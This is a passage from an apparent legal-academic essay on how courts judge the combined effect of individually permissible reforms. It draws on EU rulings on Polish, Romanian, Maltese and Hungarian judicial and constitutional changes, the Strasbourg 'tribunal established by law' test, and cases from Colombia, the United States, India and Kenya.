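In December 2017 Poland's parliament passed two laws on the courts. One let the lower house choose the 15 judges on the National Council of the Judiciary. Eight of the council's other ten seats already belonged to the political branches: six to members of parliament, one to the justice minister and one to a person chosen by the president. After the change, 23 of the 25 members came from the political branches or were chosen by them. The exceptions were the heads of the two highest courts. Parliament also cut short the four-year terms of the judges then on the council.

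The other law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and let the president decide who could stay longer. It also created a Disciplinary Chamber within the court to hear disciplinary cases against judges, as well as disputes over the employment and retirement of Supreme Court judges.

Three judges affected by the new age limit complained of age discrimination, which EU law prohibits. Poland later let them keep or regain their posts, but the Supreme Court's labour chamber still had to establish which court should decide their cases. The new law reserved such cases for the Disciplinary Chamber, so the labour chamber asked the Court of Justice whether the Disciplinary Chamber was independent enough to hear them.

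Most features of the new arrangement had a possible defence:

| Feature | Possible defence | Effect alongside the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament chooses the council's judges | Greater democratic legitimacy | The governing majority controls nominations |
| The old members' terms end early | All members then serve the same term | The new council arrives just before many posts fall vacant |
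| The chamber starts with new judges only | A new chamber needs new members | Every member has come through the new council |
| The chamber largely runs its own affairs | Judges can discipline colleagues without pressure from them | The rest of the Supreme Court has little influence over it |
| The chamber alone hears retirement disputes | Specialists decide similar cases | Judges appointed under the reform rule on challenges to it |

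The Court of Justice held that a court is not independent if its characteristics, the way it was set up and the way its members were appointed can give people legitimate doubts about its neutrality and freedom from outside influence. A challenger does not have to prove that any judge obeyed a politician.

The Court applied this standard to the council first. It accepted that one or other of the factors might "escape criticism per se" and fall within a country's own choices. Taken together, and given the circumstances in which Poland made those choices, they could still cast doubt on the council's independence. The Court reasoned the same way about the chamber. No single feature was enough to call the chamber's independence into question, but several together might be, particularly if the council that nominated its members was not independent.

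This reasoning comes close to stating the composition problem as a legal rule. The rule does not require any of the factors to be unlawful, although the case did involve an unlawful measure. The Court had already held in June 2019 that lowering the retirement age for sitting judges was unlawful.

### Minimum standards or an overall assessment

Evgeni Tanchev, the case's Advocate General, had proposed a more direct answer in June 2019. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose recommendation the judges are free to reject. According to the Court of Justice's press summary of his opinion, Tanchev started from the minimum standards that, in principle, judges elected by other judges should make up at least a majority of a judicial council, and that its members should not all leave at once. Poland's council met neither standard. Since it chose the candidates for the Disciplinary Chamber,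 Tanchev concluded that the chamber was not independent.

Under minimum standards, a government knows in advance what it may not do, and judges don't have to weigh a long list of circumstances. But these standards share the weakness Scheppele found in checklists. Applied strictly, Tanchev's majority rule would count against Spain, where parliament elects the whole council. A captured council could also pass the test. Suppose judges elect 13 of a council's 25 members, but each nomination needs 17 votes and the justice minister fills any post the council cannot agree on. The 12 political members can then block every candidate and leave the choice to the minister.

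Tanchev applied the standards with some flexibility, accepting that there is no single correct model for a council and noting that the chamber was part of a larger package. But the Court of Justice relied much more heavily on the overall assessment. In 2020 it ruled on the German state of Hesse, where members chosen by the legislature form the majority of a body that helps appoint judges. It held that this alone raises no doubt about the judges' independence. Under this approach, the Court can reach different verdicts on Poland and Hesse even when they have the same rule.

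The Court of Justice left it to the Polish judges who had asked the question to decide whether the Disciplinary Chamber was independent. In this procedure, known as a preliminary ruling, the Court interprets EU law and the national court applies it to the facts. The Court added that if the Polish judges found that the chamber was not independent, they would have to set aside the law that gave it these cases and let an independent court decide them.

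On 5 December 2019 the labour chamber ruled that neither the council nor the Disciplinary Chamber was independent. It relied on the Court of Justice's factors and on its own evidence. The people appointed to the Disciplinary Chamber had clear links to the government or parliament, and the Disciplinary Chamber had tried to have the questions to that court withdrawn.

Three chambers of the Supreme Court confirmed these findings in a joint resolution the following month. They held that any Supreme Court panel that included a judge nominated by the new council was improperly composed, but that in the lower courts a party had to show that the flawed appointment had affected independence in the particular circumstances. In April 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had already taken over, declared the resolution unconstitutional.

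### From guidance to findings

*A.B. and Others v Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa and Others* (2021) concerned five candidates for the Supreme Court whom the new council had passed over in August 2018. They could appeal, but under rules that had taken effect four weeks earlier, the council's choices became final unless every candidate appealed, which the winners had no reason to do. The president could therefore appoint the winners while the other candidates' appeals were pending, and a candidate who won an appeal could usually hope only for the next vacancy. In April 2019 parliament cancelled the pending appeals and banned new ones.

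The Court of Justice accepted that a country may sometimes offer no appeal against appointments to its highest court. But Poland had suddenly removed a remedy just when the council's independence was in doubt and many posts were open. The timing and context suggested to the Court that parliament had specifically intended to prevent review. The legal test was again whether people could reasonably doubt the new judges' independence, so it did not require proof of that intention. The Court left the final assessment to Poland's Supreme Administrative Court.

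The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also sue a member state directly in an infringement action. The Court of Justice must then decide whether the state has broken EU law, and it cannot leave that finding to a national court. The Commission brought such a case over Poland's disciplinary system in October 2019, arguing that the "combination and simultaneous introduction" of several reforms had caused a structural breakdown.

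In *Commission v Poland* (July 2021), the Court of Justice agreed that the Disciplinary Chamber was not independent. Poland had compared its council with those of other countries, and the Court accepted, citing the Hesse ruling, that a political majority on such a body is not a fault in itself. But it doubted this council because its members were chosen in a new way, the previous members' terms had been cut short, and Poland expected many vacancies at the time. The Court considered these doubts together with the chamber's own features, including pay about 40 per cent higher than in the Supreme Court's other chambers. Poland could not explain why only these judges could choose between the extra pay and academic work.

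Poland also submitted about 2,300 pages of the chamber's decisions. According to Poland's figures, the chamber had upheld 17 of the justice minister's 44 disciplinary appeals, or 39 per cent. The Supreme Court's criminal chamber, which used to hear such appeals, had upheld six of 14, or 43 per cent. The Court replied that the complaint concerned whether people could see the chamber as independent, not how it had decided particular cases.

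The drawback of this reply is that a body that behaves well cannot use its record to clear itself. But the figures were weak evidence of good behaviour, because they covered few cases and could not capture how many judges had avoided a ruling that might have brought them before the chamber. As the Court noted, the mere prospect of disciplinary proceedings before such a body can affect judges' independence.

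By December 2023 the Court had also made a combined assessment in a preliminary ruling. *Independence of the Judiciary* (2024), a fact sheet from the Court's research department, describes a request from another new chamber of the Polish Supreme Court, which handled election disputes and could overturn final judgments. The Court normally presumes that a national court is independent enough to send it questions, but this time it examined six factors, including the council's membership, the weakened appeals and the president's decision to appoint the judges while a court order had suspended their nominations. It concluded that the three judges who had sent the request were not an independent tribunal, and refused to answer.

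Two final judgments had made that step easier, one from the European Court of Human Rights and one from Poland's Supreme Administrative Court. In September 2021 the Polish court had annulled the resolution nominating the three judges, but they remained in office and were still sending questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

### Romania's prosecutors and Malta's prime minister

The Court has applied this approach to Romania as well as Poland. In May 2021 it ruled on three Romanian reforms: an interim appointment to the head of the body that investigates judges for misconduct, a special section of prosecutors for crimes by judges and prosecutors, and new rules on judges' personal liability for errors. *Romanian version of the rule of law crisis comes to the ECJ* (2022), a commentary in the *Common Market Law Review*, explains that anyone could move a corruption case from specialist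 anti-corruption prosecutors to the special section by filing a complaint against a judge or prosecutor involved in the case. The section had few prosecutors, too little expertise and too much work. The Court saw a risk that these shortcomings would together delay both corruption investigations and the cases of the judges under suspicion.

The Court set a separate test for each of the three reforms and looked at combined effect only within one of them, by considering how several factors interacted. It did not decide whether the three reforms together put more pressure on judges than each did alone. It again left the final assessment to the national courts.

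A month earlier, in *Repubblika* (2021), the Court had accepted Malta's system for appointing judges, even though the prime minister's decisive say might make it look worse than Poland's. When Malta joined the EU in 2004, its constitution only required candidates to meet certain conditions, such as professional experience. A 2016 amendment added an independent committee to assess candidates and required the prime minister to give parliament reasons for appointing anyone the committee had not recommended. The Court found that the committee strengthened judicial independence, but it accepted the system only on the condition that prime ministers departed from the committee's advice in exceptional circumstances alone.

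The judgment also introduced a ban on regression. A member state must share the EU's values in order to join, so it may not later change its laws in a way that reduces the protection of the rule of law. Judges can therefore compare a reform with the country's own earlier laws. A country whose judges had always elected the judicial council could not defend giving that power to the government just by pointing out that Malta's prime minister has as much influence.

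The ban has no fixed threshold like the 10 percentage points in the earlier example of five checks, so a series of reductions is not exempt merely because each one is small. But judges still have to decide what counts as a reduction. If a reform weakens one safeguard and strengthens another, they must assess the whole system to tell whether protection has fallen. The ban also helps less in a country that joined with weak courts, because there was less protection to preserve.

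### The Strasbourg test

The European Court of Human Rights reaches similar results in a different way. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before a tribunal "established by law". In December 2020 the court set out a test for flawed appointments in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland*. An expert committee had recommended 15 candidates for Iceland's new Court of Appeal, and the justice minister had replaced four of them without adequate reasons. One of the replacements sat on the panel that rejected Ástráðsson's appeal against a conviction for traffic offences.

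The Strasbourg judges ask three questions:

1. Was there a manifest breach of the country's own law?
2. Did the breach concern a fundamental rule for appointing judges?
3. Did the national courts review the complaint effectively and provide a remedy?

Iceland's Supreme Court had found that the minister broke the law, but it upheld the conviction without properly considering whether the breach had deprived Ástráðsson of a lawful tribunal. The Strasbourg court therefore found a violation.

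The first question could hinder complaints about lawful measures, since a government with enough votes can change domestic law before it makes the appointments. But the court said that an appointment procedure might comply with domestic rules on its face and still defeat the purpose of the Convention right, in which case it would go on to the other two questions.

In *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (2021), a barrister complained that Poland's Disciplinary Chamber, which had dealt with her case, was not a tribunal established by law. The Polish courts disagreed about whether anyone had broken domestic law. The Constitutional Tribunal had approved parliament's election of the judicial council, while the Supreme Court had found the council not independent. The European Court of Human Rights found the Supreme Court's reasoning more convincing. It held that the council's lack of independence was a manifest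 breach of a fundamental rule, for which Polish law offered no remedy.

The Supreme Court had reached its finding by following *A.K.*, so the combined assessment became part of the Strasbourg test through Polish law. If the governing party had also controlled the labour chamber in 2019, the Strasbourg court might have had no Polish judgment to rely on. It would then have had to reject the Constitutional Tribunal's view on its own or use the exception for procedures that comply only on their face.

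The following year, in *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), the court considered the early removal of a judge from the council. It placed his case in the context of successive reforms that had weakened judicial independence, but the specific violation it found was that he had no access to a court to challenge his removal. In such a judgment, the court can recognise a pattern yet remedy only one part of it.

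### Hungary and the EU's founding values

Most of these cases concerned courts. Hungary's Budget Council, its election law and its long terms for auditors also affected who could hold the government to account, but a rule on judicial independence does not cover them. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union might, since it lists the EU's values more broadly, including democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. For years lawyers disagreed about whether a state could breach Article 2 without also breaching a more specific rule.

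In *Commission v Hungary*, decided on 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice found a free-standing breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union for the first time. The case concerned a law of June 2021 that the Hungarian government presented as child protection. The law amended several existing acts, on subjects such as advertising, the media and schools, to restrict minors' access to content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or changes of gender. The Court based its finding on what it called a "coordinated series of discriminatory measures".

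The word "coordinated" shows that the Court considered how the measures related to one another. But the case is a limited precedent. The measures also broke other EU rules, so the Court did not have to decide whether a series of lawful measures could breach Article 2, which sets out the EU's values. It also treated several rights violations as only an indication of such a breach, so counting violations is not enough to establish one.

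The Hungarian law also differed in subject. It singled out a minority, so a court could test every part of it against the principle of equal treatment. A package that combines a debt veto, a power to dissolve parliament and long terms of office has no such common feature. Its parts are connected by their effect on accountability, and a court would have to show that connection by tracing how they work together. The judgment makes that argument easier to make because it confirms that Article 2 can support a claim of its own, but nobody has yet won such a case over lawful measures.

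### Bundling violations in one case

The Commission usually brings a separate infringement action for each violation. In 2013 Scheppele proposed that it use its existing powers to combine several violations in one "systemic infringement action" and argue that together they show a deeper breach of the EU's basic principles.

In January 2012 the European Commission opened three separate proceedings against Hungary on the same day, over the judges' retirement age, the data protection authority and the independence of the central bank. Hungary settled the dispute over the bank and lost the other two cases. Because the retirement case was decided as a matter of age discrimination, the ruling left the new system for appointing judges in place. In a combined case, the Commission could have argued that Hungary was replacing the people who supervised its government, and asked for a remedy that restored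 their independence.

Scheppele's proposal had a partial precedent. In 2005 the Court of Justice found that Ireland had failed to enforce EU waste rules in a general and persistent way, after the Commission used individual cases of illegal dumping to show a wider practice. Those cases all involved the same offence, whereas Scheppele's proposal goes further and would combine different kinds of violation. A judge's early retirement and a data commissioner's dismissal, for example, break different rules and have a common meaning only in context.

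Bundling also has risks. A large case takes longer to prepare and prove, and if the Court rejected the broad claim, the government could present the defeat as approval of its whole programme. The Commission can reduce that risk by also pleading the specific violations, as it did in the Hungarian case decided in 2026. A harder limitation is that Scheppele's action would reveal a pattern only among acts that are already unlawful. If each measure were lawful on its own, the Commission would still need a rule, like the one in *A.K.*, that such measures can together break the law.

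### Vagueness, delay and the burden on national judges

The overall assessment gives judges little guidance on how much weight each factor deserves. Soon after *A.K.*, Platon wrote in *Writing Between the Lines* (2019) that the ruling probably fell short of the high expectations for it. A government that wants to reform its courts honestly may also struggle to tell in advance which combination of changes would go too far.

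Later cases have made the test less vague. The same warning signs recur: politicians gain control of appointments, the old members leave early, many posts become vacant at once, and unsuccessful candidates lose an effective appeal. The Court has also accepted a political majority in Hesse and the prime minister's role in Malta, so political influence on appointments does not always fail the test. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a government could design its reform around a precise list. It remains unclear how far doubts about one institution should extend beyond it. Poland's new council has nominated some 3,000 judges, and treating all their judgments as void would harm people who had nothing to do with the reforms.

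Delay is the more serious practical objection. Poland created the Disciplinary Chamber in December 2017, and the Court did not rule it unlawful until July 2021. Hungary's 2021 law stayed in force for nearly five years before the judgment on Article 2. The Court can order a state to suspend a measure while a case is pending. It did so over the Polish retirement law in late 2018, and Poland reinstated the Supreme Court judges who had already been forced to retire. But the Court did not order Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's work on judges' disciplinary cases until April 2020. Poland did not fully comply with the Court's orders, and in October 2021 the Court fined it one million euros a day. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 but left the judicial council's appointment rules in place.

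The Commission can prove a combination more easily if it waits until all the parts exist. But this explains little of the delay over Poland, where most of the important parts were already law by the end of 2017.

Many of the cases have come from national judges. By March 2021, Polish courts had sent the Court of Justice 35 requests for preliminary rulings about the breakdown of the rule of law, according to Pech (2021), in *Polish ruling party's "fake judges" before the European Court of Justice*. The Commission had brought three infringement actions.

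The 2022 commentary on the Romanian case gives several reasons for leaving decisions to national courts. National courts know the country's institutions better, and the Court of Justice has little means of checking facts in the preliminary ruling procedure. Judges who feel under attack may also present those facts selectively, which is a further reason for the Court to answer cautiously. Requests from national courts can alert the Commission to problems it has missed, and EU law allows these courts to set aside national rules that they otherwise could not. In Romania, the government responsible for the reforms had left office by the time of the judgment, so the Court could reasonably expect other institutions to help correct the problems.

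The same reasons were much less persuasive in Poland, where the government was still in power and could have judges punished. The official in charge of disciplinary investigations opened inquiries into three judges who had sent questions to Luxembourg. In *A.K.*, the Court had told Polish judges to consider possible irregularities in the appointment of the council's members. A judge in Olsztyn ordered parliament to produce the lists of people who had supported the candidates, which could have shown whether there were irregularities. In February 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber suspended him.

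## How have courts outside Europe treated combinations of permissible rules?

The European rulings mostly protected judicial independence. In February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning to protect a whole system of checks on the president. Álvaro Uribe had won the presidency in 2002 and again in 2006, after Congress amended the constitution to allow one re-election. His supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on a third term. The Court stopped the referendum by seven votes to two in judgment C-141 of 2010.

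### Colombia's third term

Colombia's constitution lets the Corte Constitucional review amendments only for procedural errors. In 2003 the Court reasoned that correct procedure includes having the power to make the amendment. Congress and the voters may amend the constitution, but they have no power to replace it with a different one. Under this "substitution of the constitution" doctrine, an amendment that amounts to a replacement is void even if everyone followed the prescribed steps. The Court's *C-303/10* (2010) relies on the view that every democratic constitution limits the amending power, even if it marks no clause as unamendable.

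Judges who apply the doctrine identify a defining element of the constitution, work out what the amendment would do to it, and ask whether the result is still a version of that element. The first re-election passed this test in 2005. *Intervencion ciudadana referendo 2009* (Colectivo de Abogados, 2009), a brief against the referendum, quotes a passage showing that the Court accepted a second term because an absolute time limit remained. The new proposal also had an absolute limit, of three terms, so the Court needed another reason to treat twelve years differently from eight.

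It found one in the rules on appointments. The drafters of 1991 expected each president to leave after four years. They gave the president a part in choosing many of the officials who would act as checks, but staggered the terms so that one president would help choose only some of them. The president can replace two of the five appointed members of the central bank's board every four years. The Supreme Court picks the prosecutor general from three names the president submits. The lower house picks the ombudsman, and the Senate fills three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats for eight-year terms, also from presidential lists. A president who stayed for twelve years would have helped fill all these posts, some of them more than once. Nobody had proposed changing the appointment rules, but the Court concluded that the longer tenure would upset the separation of powers.

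In the earlier example of five checks, one reviewer compared each removal by itself with the original system and approved all five. The Colombian judges instead compared the original system with everything that would be in force after the amendment. This method catches a series of small steps because earlier steps count towards the total.

A one-term president could replace two of the five bank members, and a two-term president four. With the finance minister, who also sits on the seven-member board, those four make a majority. The decisive change at the bank therefore came with the re-election that the Court had approved in 2005, which is also a weakness in the Court's record. Moreno Millán, in *Reelección presidencial y alteraciones a la constitución de 1991*, judges that the distribution of powers favoured the executive and needed changing.

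Appointment did not always bring control. From the middle of 2009, the Supreme Court refused to choose a prosecutor general from Uribe's list. The Constitutional Court was predicting a loss of independence, much as the European judges in *A.K.* asked whether there were reasonable doubts about independence, without requiring proof of obedience.

The referendum would probably have failed in court anyway. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010), its official summary of the ruling, the signature campaign spent more than six times the permitted total and took single donations of up to almost thirty times the limit, through an association that the organisers controlled. The text voters signed would have allowed a third term only after a break, but a Senate committee changed it to allow one immediately. The lower house opened a special session at five past midnight, some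 18 hours before the official gazette published the decree calling it. The Court considered the financial irregularities together and found a grave violation of democratic principles. C-141 is therefore good evidence that judges can trace a combined effect, but weaker evidence that they would annul a popular amendment because of that effect alone.

Uribe accepted the ruling, and his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election that year.

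### Two layers of protection

The US Supreme Court has rejected a combination of two rules after accepting each kind of rule separately. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets, appointed the board's five members and could dismiss them only for serious faults. The president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

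In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress could not combine the two protections from dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that if the SEC could dismiss Board members freely, it would be responsible for whatever they did, and the president could hold the commissioners to account for their supervision. With the second layer of protection, the SEC is responsible only for deciding whether a member's conduct is bad enough to justify dismissal. If the president disagrees with that decision, he usually cannot dismiss anyone over it. Roberts wrote that the added layer "does not merely add to the Board's independence, but transforms it". Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the appeals court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Co. Accounting Oversight Board* (2008), had called the arrangement "Humphrey's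 Executor squared", after the 1935 ruling that allowed the first layer.

Striking down either layer would have restored a structure the Court had previously accepted. The Court struck down the lower one, so the Board stayed in place and the SEC could dismiss its members at will.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that the second layer made any difference to the president's power. He went through the possible disagreements:

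| President wants to | SEC wants to | Effect of the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the member | Keep the member | None |
| Dismiss the member | Dismiss the member | Stops both unless there is good cause |
| Dismiss the member | Keep the member | None, because the first layer already protects the SEC's choice |
| Keep the member | Dismiss the member | Hinders the SEC, which helps the president |

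Breyer called the layer's overall effect indeterminate because it hurts the president in one case and helps in another. The majority replied that the president and the SEC might agree that a member should go but disagree about whether there was good cause, or that the SEC might use the rule as an excuse. Breyer thought such cases unusual, and he was probably right that the layer would rarely change who kept a job. But the majority was also concerned that if the SEC could say the law prevented it from removing a bad regulator, voters could not tell whom to hold responsible.

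Breyer also wanted to consider more of the statute. No Board rule took effect without the SEC's approval, and the SEC could rewrite the rules it had approved, so it could largely control the Board without dismissing anyone. Roberts answered that the Board could still take significant enforcement action on its own. Both justices reviewed a combination of rules, but Roberts considered two rules on dismissal, while Breyer added the rules on supervision, which offset them. A court that reviews combined effects has to decide which rules to include, and that choice may settle the case.

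### Rules on a single axis

Lower courts soon tried to extend the idea. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. Congress lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the payments, and the FCC relies on a private company to estimate the costs. In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that this combination was unconstitutional, without deciding whether Congress had given the FCC too much discretion or whether the FCC had given the company too much.

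In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan explained that the two protections in the 2010 case worked "on a single axis", since both limited the president's power to dismiss officials, and each made the other's effect worse. The two complaints about the telephone fund concerned different issues, namely whether an agency was making law and whether a private body was governing. Because the FCC was doing only executive work and the company was only giving advice, neither arrangement raised a problem that the other could make worse.

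That reasoning is sound if each power is either present or absent, because combining two absent powers does not create one. It would be a poor rule where powers come in degrees. In the earlier example of newspaper fines, the new power and the loss of review would fall under different legal headings, yet each made the other more harmful. They would share an axis only if a court defined it as the control of abuse. Kagan warned against defining an axis "impossibly broadly", but gave no method for telling when a definition is too broad.

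Later rulings on dismissal have made the 2010 decision less important. In May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court let President Donald Trump's removal of a labour-board member stand while the case continued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. These presumably include the SEC's.

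If the president can dismiss SEC commissioners freely, a law that again protected the Board's members would create only one layer of protection. The 2010 reasoning seems to allow that, but *Slaughter* may not, because the Court left open how far Congress can protect officials whom agency heads appoint. The rule against stacking still matters where an upper layer survives, as at the Federal Reserve, whose governors' protection the Court upheld on the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

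*Slaughter* also makes the 2010 case a weaker example of the composition problem. The Court accepted the first layer in 2010 because neither side had asked it to reconsider the precedent. In *Slaughter*, sixteen years later, it found that layer unlawful by itself. The Court's 2010 reasoning also strengthened the executive by protecting the president's control over officials, whereas the Colombian Court's reasoning restrained the executive.

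### Amendments in India and Kenya

India has the best-known doctrine for reviewing constitutional amendments. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any article of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. The Court has never listed all the features of that structure, but they include judicial review, free elections and the separation of powers. The test depends on what an amendment does to these features, so in principle it could cover harm caused by several amendments together.

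Indian judges usually test amendments one at a time. The Forty-second Amendment of 1976 had 59 clauses, and in *Minerva Mills* (1980) the Court struck down the two that the parties had challenged, one of which declared parliament's amending power unlimited. The Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that parliament had shielded from review, grew from 13 laws to 284. In *I.R. Coelho* (2007) the Court held that each addition since the 1973 ruling had to pass the basic structure test, but it did not ask whether the list as a whole had become too long.

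The Court came closer to reviewing rules in combination in 2015. A constitutional amendment had created a commission of three senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons" to choose judges. A companion statute let any two members block a candidate, even one whom all three judges supported. The Court annulled both measures by four votes to one. But many of its objections concerned the commission's membership alone, and none of these leading cases struck down an amendment merely because of what earlier, valid amendments had done.

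Another gap in the doctrine is that India's Supreme Court cannot annul an ordinary law simply for violating the basic structure, as it confirmed in 2024. This limit had already mattered in a case about Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1975 a court annulled her election to parliament for breaches of electoral law. Parliament then changed that law retroactively and amended the constitution to put her election beyond the reach of the courts. In November the Supreme Court struck down the clause protecting her election but upheld the retroactive statute, because most of the judges who discussed the point thought the basic structure limited only amendments. She kept her seat. An Indian government that relied on ordinary laws would therefore face narrower review than one that amended the constitution.

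In March 2022, Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine in a case about the Building Bridges Initiative, a package of 74 constitutional amendments backed by President Uhuru Kenyatta. The package would have created the office of prime minister and 70 new parliamentary constituencies. The Court held that Kenya's constitution already protects its core by requiring a referendum for the most important changes. It still stopped the package, mainly because the president had started it through the "popular initiative" route, which the constitution reserves for citizens.

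The High Court had also ruled that voters must be able to decide each amendment separately, but the Supreme Court called that question premature. Separate votes would stop a government from attaching an unpopular change to popular ones, as Turkey's did in 2010. They would not help voters judge how the changes work together, since each question would cover only one change. In the two-check example, someone who wanted to keep either the court or the auditor could not express that preference in two separate votes. A fair procedure might need both separate votes and an official account of how the proposals interact.

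### Adding up burdens on rights

American judges are more used to adding up harms when one person's rights are at stake. In *Cumulative Constitutional Rights*, Abrams and Garrett (2017) distinguish "aggregate harm", such as several errors at one trial, from "hybrid" claims that join different rights. In *Adopting the Cumulative Harm Framework to Address Second-Generation Discrimination*, Galván (2021) explains that an appeal court may find a trial unfair because of its combined errors even if no single error made it unfair. The errors to be combined are easy to define because they all occurred at one trial, and the question is clearly whether the defendant received a fair hearing.

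In *Wilson v. Seiter* (1991), the Supreme Court held that several prison conditions can together be cruel and unusual punishment only if they combine to deprive a prisoner of one identifiable need. A prisoner cannot add up unrelated discomforts. The Court's example, which is more intuitive than Kagan's, was a cold cell at night combined with a failure to provide blankets. Kagan applied the same single-axis idea 34 years later.

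Galván also wants courts to consider the combined effects of separate laws, including restrictions on abortion. Courts usually asked whether each restriction was an undue burden on its own. The federal right to abortion has since ended, but the same calculation applies to any service. Suppose a patient needs one visit to a clinic half an hour away, an hour of travel in total. A rule that requires two visits adds one hour. A rule that closes the clinic, so that the nearest one is three hours away, adds five. Together the rules add eleven hours, because the patient makes the longer journey twice. A judge who reviewed the rules separately and added the results would expect six.

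Hybrid claims, which combine a claim of religious freedom with a claim under another right, have been less successful. In 1990 the US Supreme Court suggested that a religious freedom claim might be stronger when joined to another right, such as free speech. Critics replied that the religious claim adds nothing if the other claim succeeds on its own, and that it is hard to see why two claims that fail separately should succeed together.

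The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the police. Judges traditionally consider each step of an investigation separately and ask whether it was a search. Under the "mosaic theory", steps that are not searches separately can become one together. A federal appeals court adopted the theory in 2010, in a case where police had tracked a man's car for 28 days. A month of journeys can reveal much more than a single journey, including a person's religion, illnesses and friendships. Orin Kerr, a specialist in the law of searches, made the fullest case against the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012).

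Kerr's objection is compatible with this. He argued that judges would have no principled way to decide how many days of surveillance are too many, or whether tracking a car counts together with phone records or with another agency's cameras. If day 28 turned the whole operation into a search, they would also have to decide whether a court must exclude the evidence from day one. He thought legislatures could set such limits better, and that technology would change before the courts had agreed on answers.

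The Supreme Court later partly supported both sides. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records is a search, partly because of how much such records reveal. It did not say whether obtaining six days of records would be. But Kerr's objections are weaker when applied to court review of constitutional reforms. Police officers make thousands of quick decisions and need to know the rule beforehand. A parliament changes the structure of the state far less often, has lawyers to advise it, and can usually pass a corrected law if a court objects.

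### Which claims succeed

The combinations that judges accepted have more in common than the subjects of the cases suggest:

| Claim | Rules in the set | Function at stake | How one rule worsens the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's third term | Longer tenure and existing appointment powers | Independent checks on the president | One president helps choose more of the officials who act as checks |
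| Accounting board | Two protections from dismissal | The president's responsibility for officials | The SEC may decline to act, and the president cannot overrule it |
| Cold prison cell | Low temperature and no blankets | Warmth | The prisoner cannot make up for the cold |

In each case, the set of rules was small, and the judges could name one function that was lost and explain step by step how the rules caused the loss. The challenge to the telephone fund also involved only two rules, but the Fifth Circuit named democratic accountability in general and did not show how one delegation made the other worse.

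By this standard, a challenge to Hungary's two budget rules would have been strong. It would have involved only two rules, which together threatened an elected majority's ability to stay in office through a veto in late March followed by the dissolution of parliament. A claim against everything that Fidesz did from 2010 to 2014 would have been much harder to prove, because some of the measures were harmless and others offset one another. But the Constitutional Court could not have reviewed even the two budget rules, because both were in the constitution.

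Even courts with jurisdiction have reasons to refuse. They normally decide a dispute about a particular act, and the deadline for challenging earlier acts in a series may have passed, or a court may already have upheld them. If several lawful rules cause the harm together, judges must choose which to annul, and that can look like making policy. Breyer added that judges understand the practical workings of government less well than the politicians who designed the Board. Its statute had passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. A near-unanimous vote is some evidence that a law favours no party, though it does not show that anyone noticed how the law's protections would combine with older ones.

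Drafters could make the task easier by naming the function in the constitution. In *The Counter-Playbook*, Gardbaum (2020) argues that populist leaders who set out to dismantle constitutional democracy have mainly attacked the separation of powers. He proposes an "anti-concentration principle" to make that harder. The principle is chiefly a guide for designing institutions, and Gardbaum accepts that dispersing power can make a government less effective and responsive. But if drafters wrote it into a constitution, judges would have a text to apply to combinations that no specific clause forbids.

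They would also need a case before the harm occurred. Colombia's constitution requires the Court to review every law that calls a constitutional referendum, so the Court could decide C-141 without a plaintiff who had already been harmed. It ruled during Uribe's second term, before a third could let him make more appointments.

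## Can arguments from combined effect be turned against any reform?

Colombia's judges stopped a popular president from seeking re-election partly because of how a third term would affect other institutions. A critic could make the same kind of prediction about almost any government that changes several institutions at once, including one trying to repair them. Péter Magyar's government faced this criticism in the summer of 2026, when it used its two-thirds majority to rewrite parts of Hungary's constitution and remove officials Fidesz had chosen.

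### The objection

Laws affect one another all the time, so a critic looking for a worrying combination has many to examine. Twelve reforms form 66 pairs, or 4,083 combinations if larger groups are included. Suppose all twelve are harmless, but a hostile reader has a one in twenty chance of seeing a plausible danger in any given pair. On average that reader will find about three alarming pairs, and will find at least one 97 per cent of the time if the pairs are independent. Finding an alarming combination is therefore very weak evidence against the government, because the search would almost always succeed even if the reforms were harmless.

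The critic also chooses what to compare the reforms with. If a government abolishes a veto that its predecessor created five years earlier, the country has one check fewer than last year but the same number as six years ago. Calling the change a restoration does not settle which comparison is right. Dixon and Landau describe restorative constitutionalism as an attempt to return to an earlier constitutional order, but Daly (2023), in *Constitutional Repair*, argues that repair after democratic decline is often hard to describe so simply. People who agree on going back still have to choose a date, and each party will tend to prefer a time when the institutions suited it.

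Even with an agreed starting point, somebody has to decide how much damage is too much, and arithmetic alone cannot justify one limit over another. In the example of five checks, a reviewer who updates the baseline and allows a rise of 10 percentage points objects to the third removal, while one who allows 15 points does not object until the fourth.

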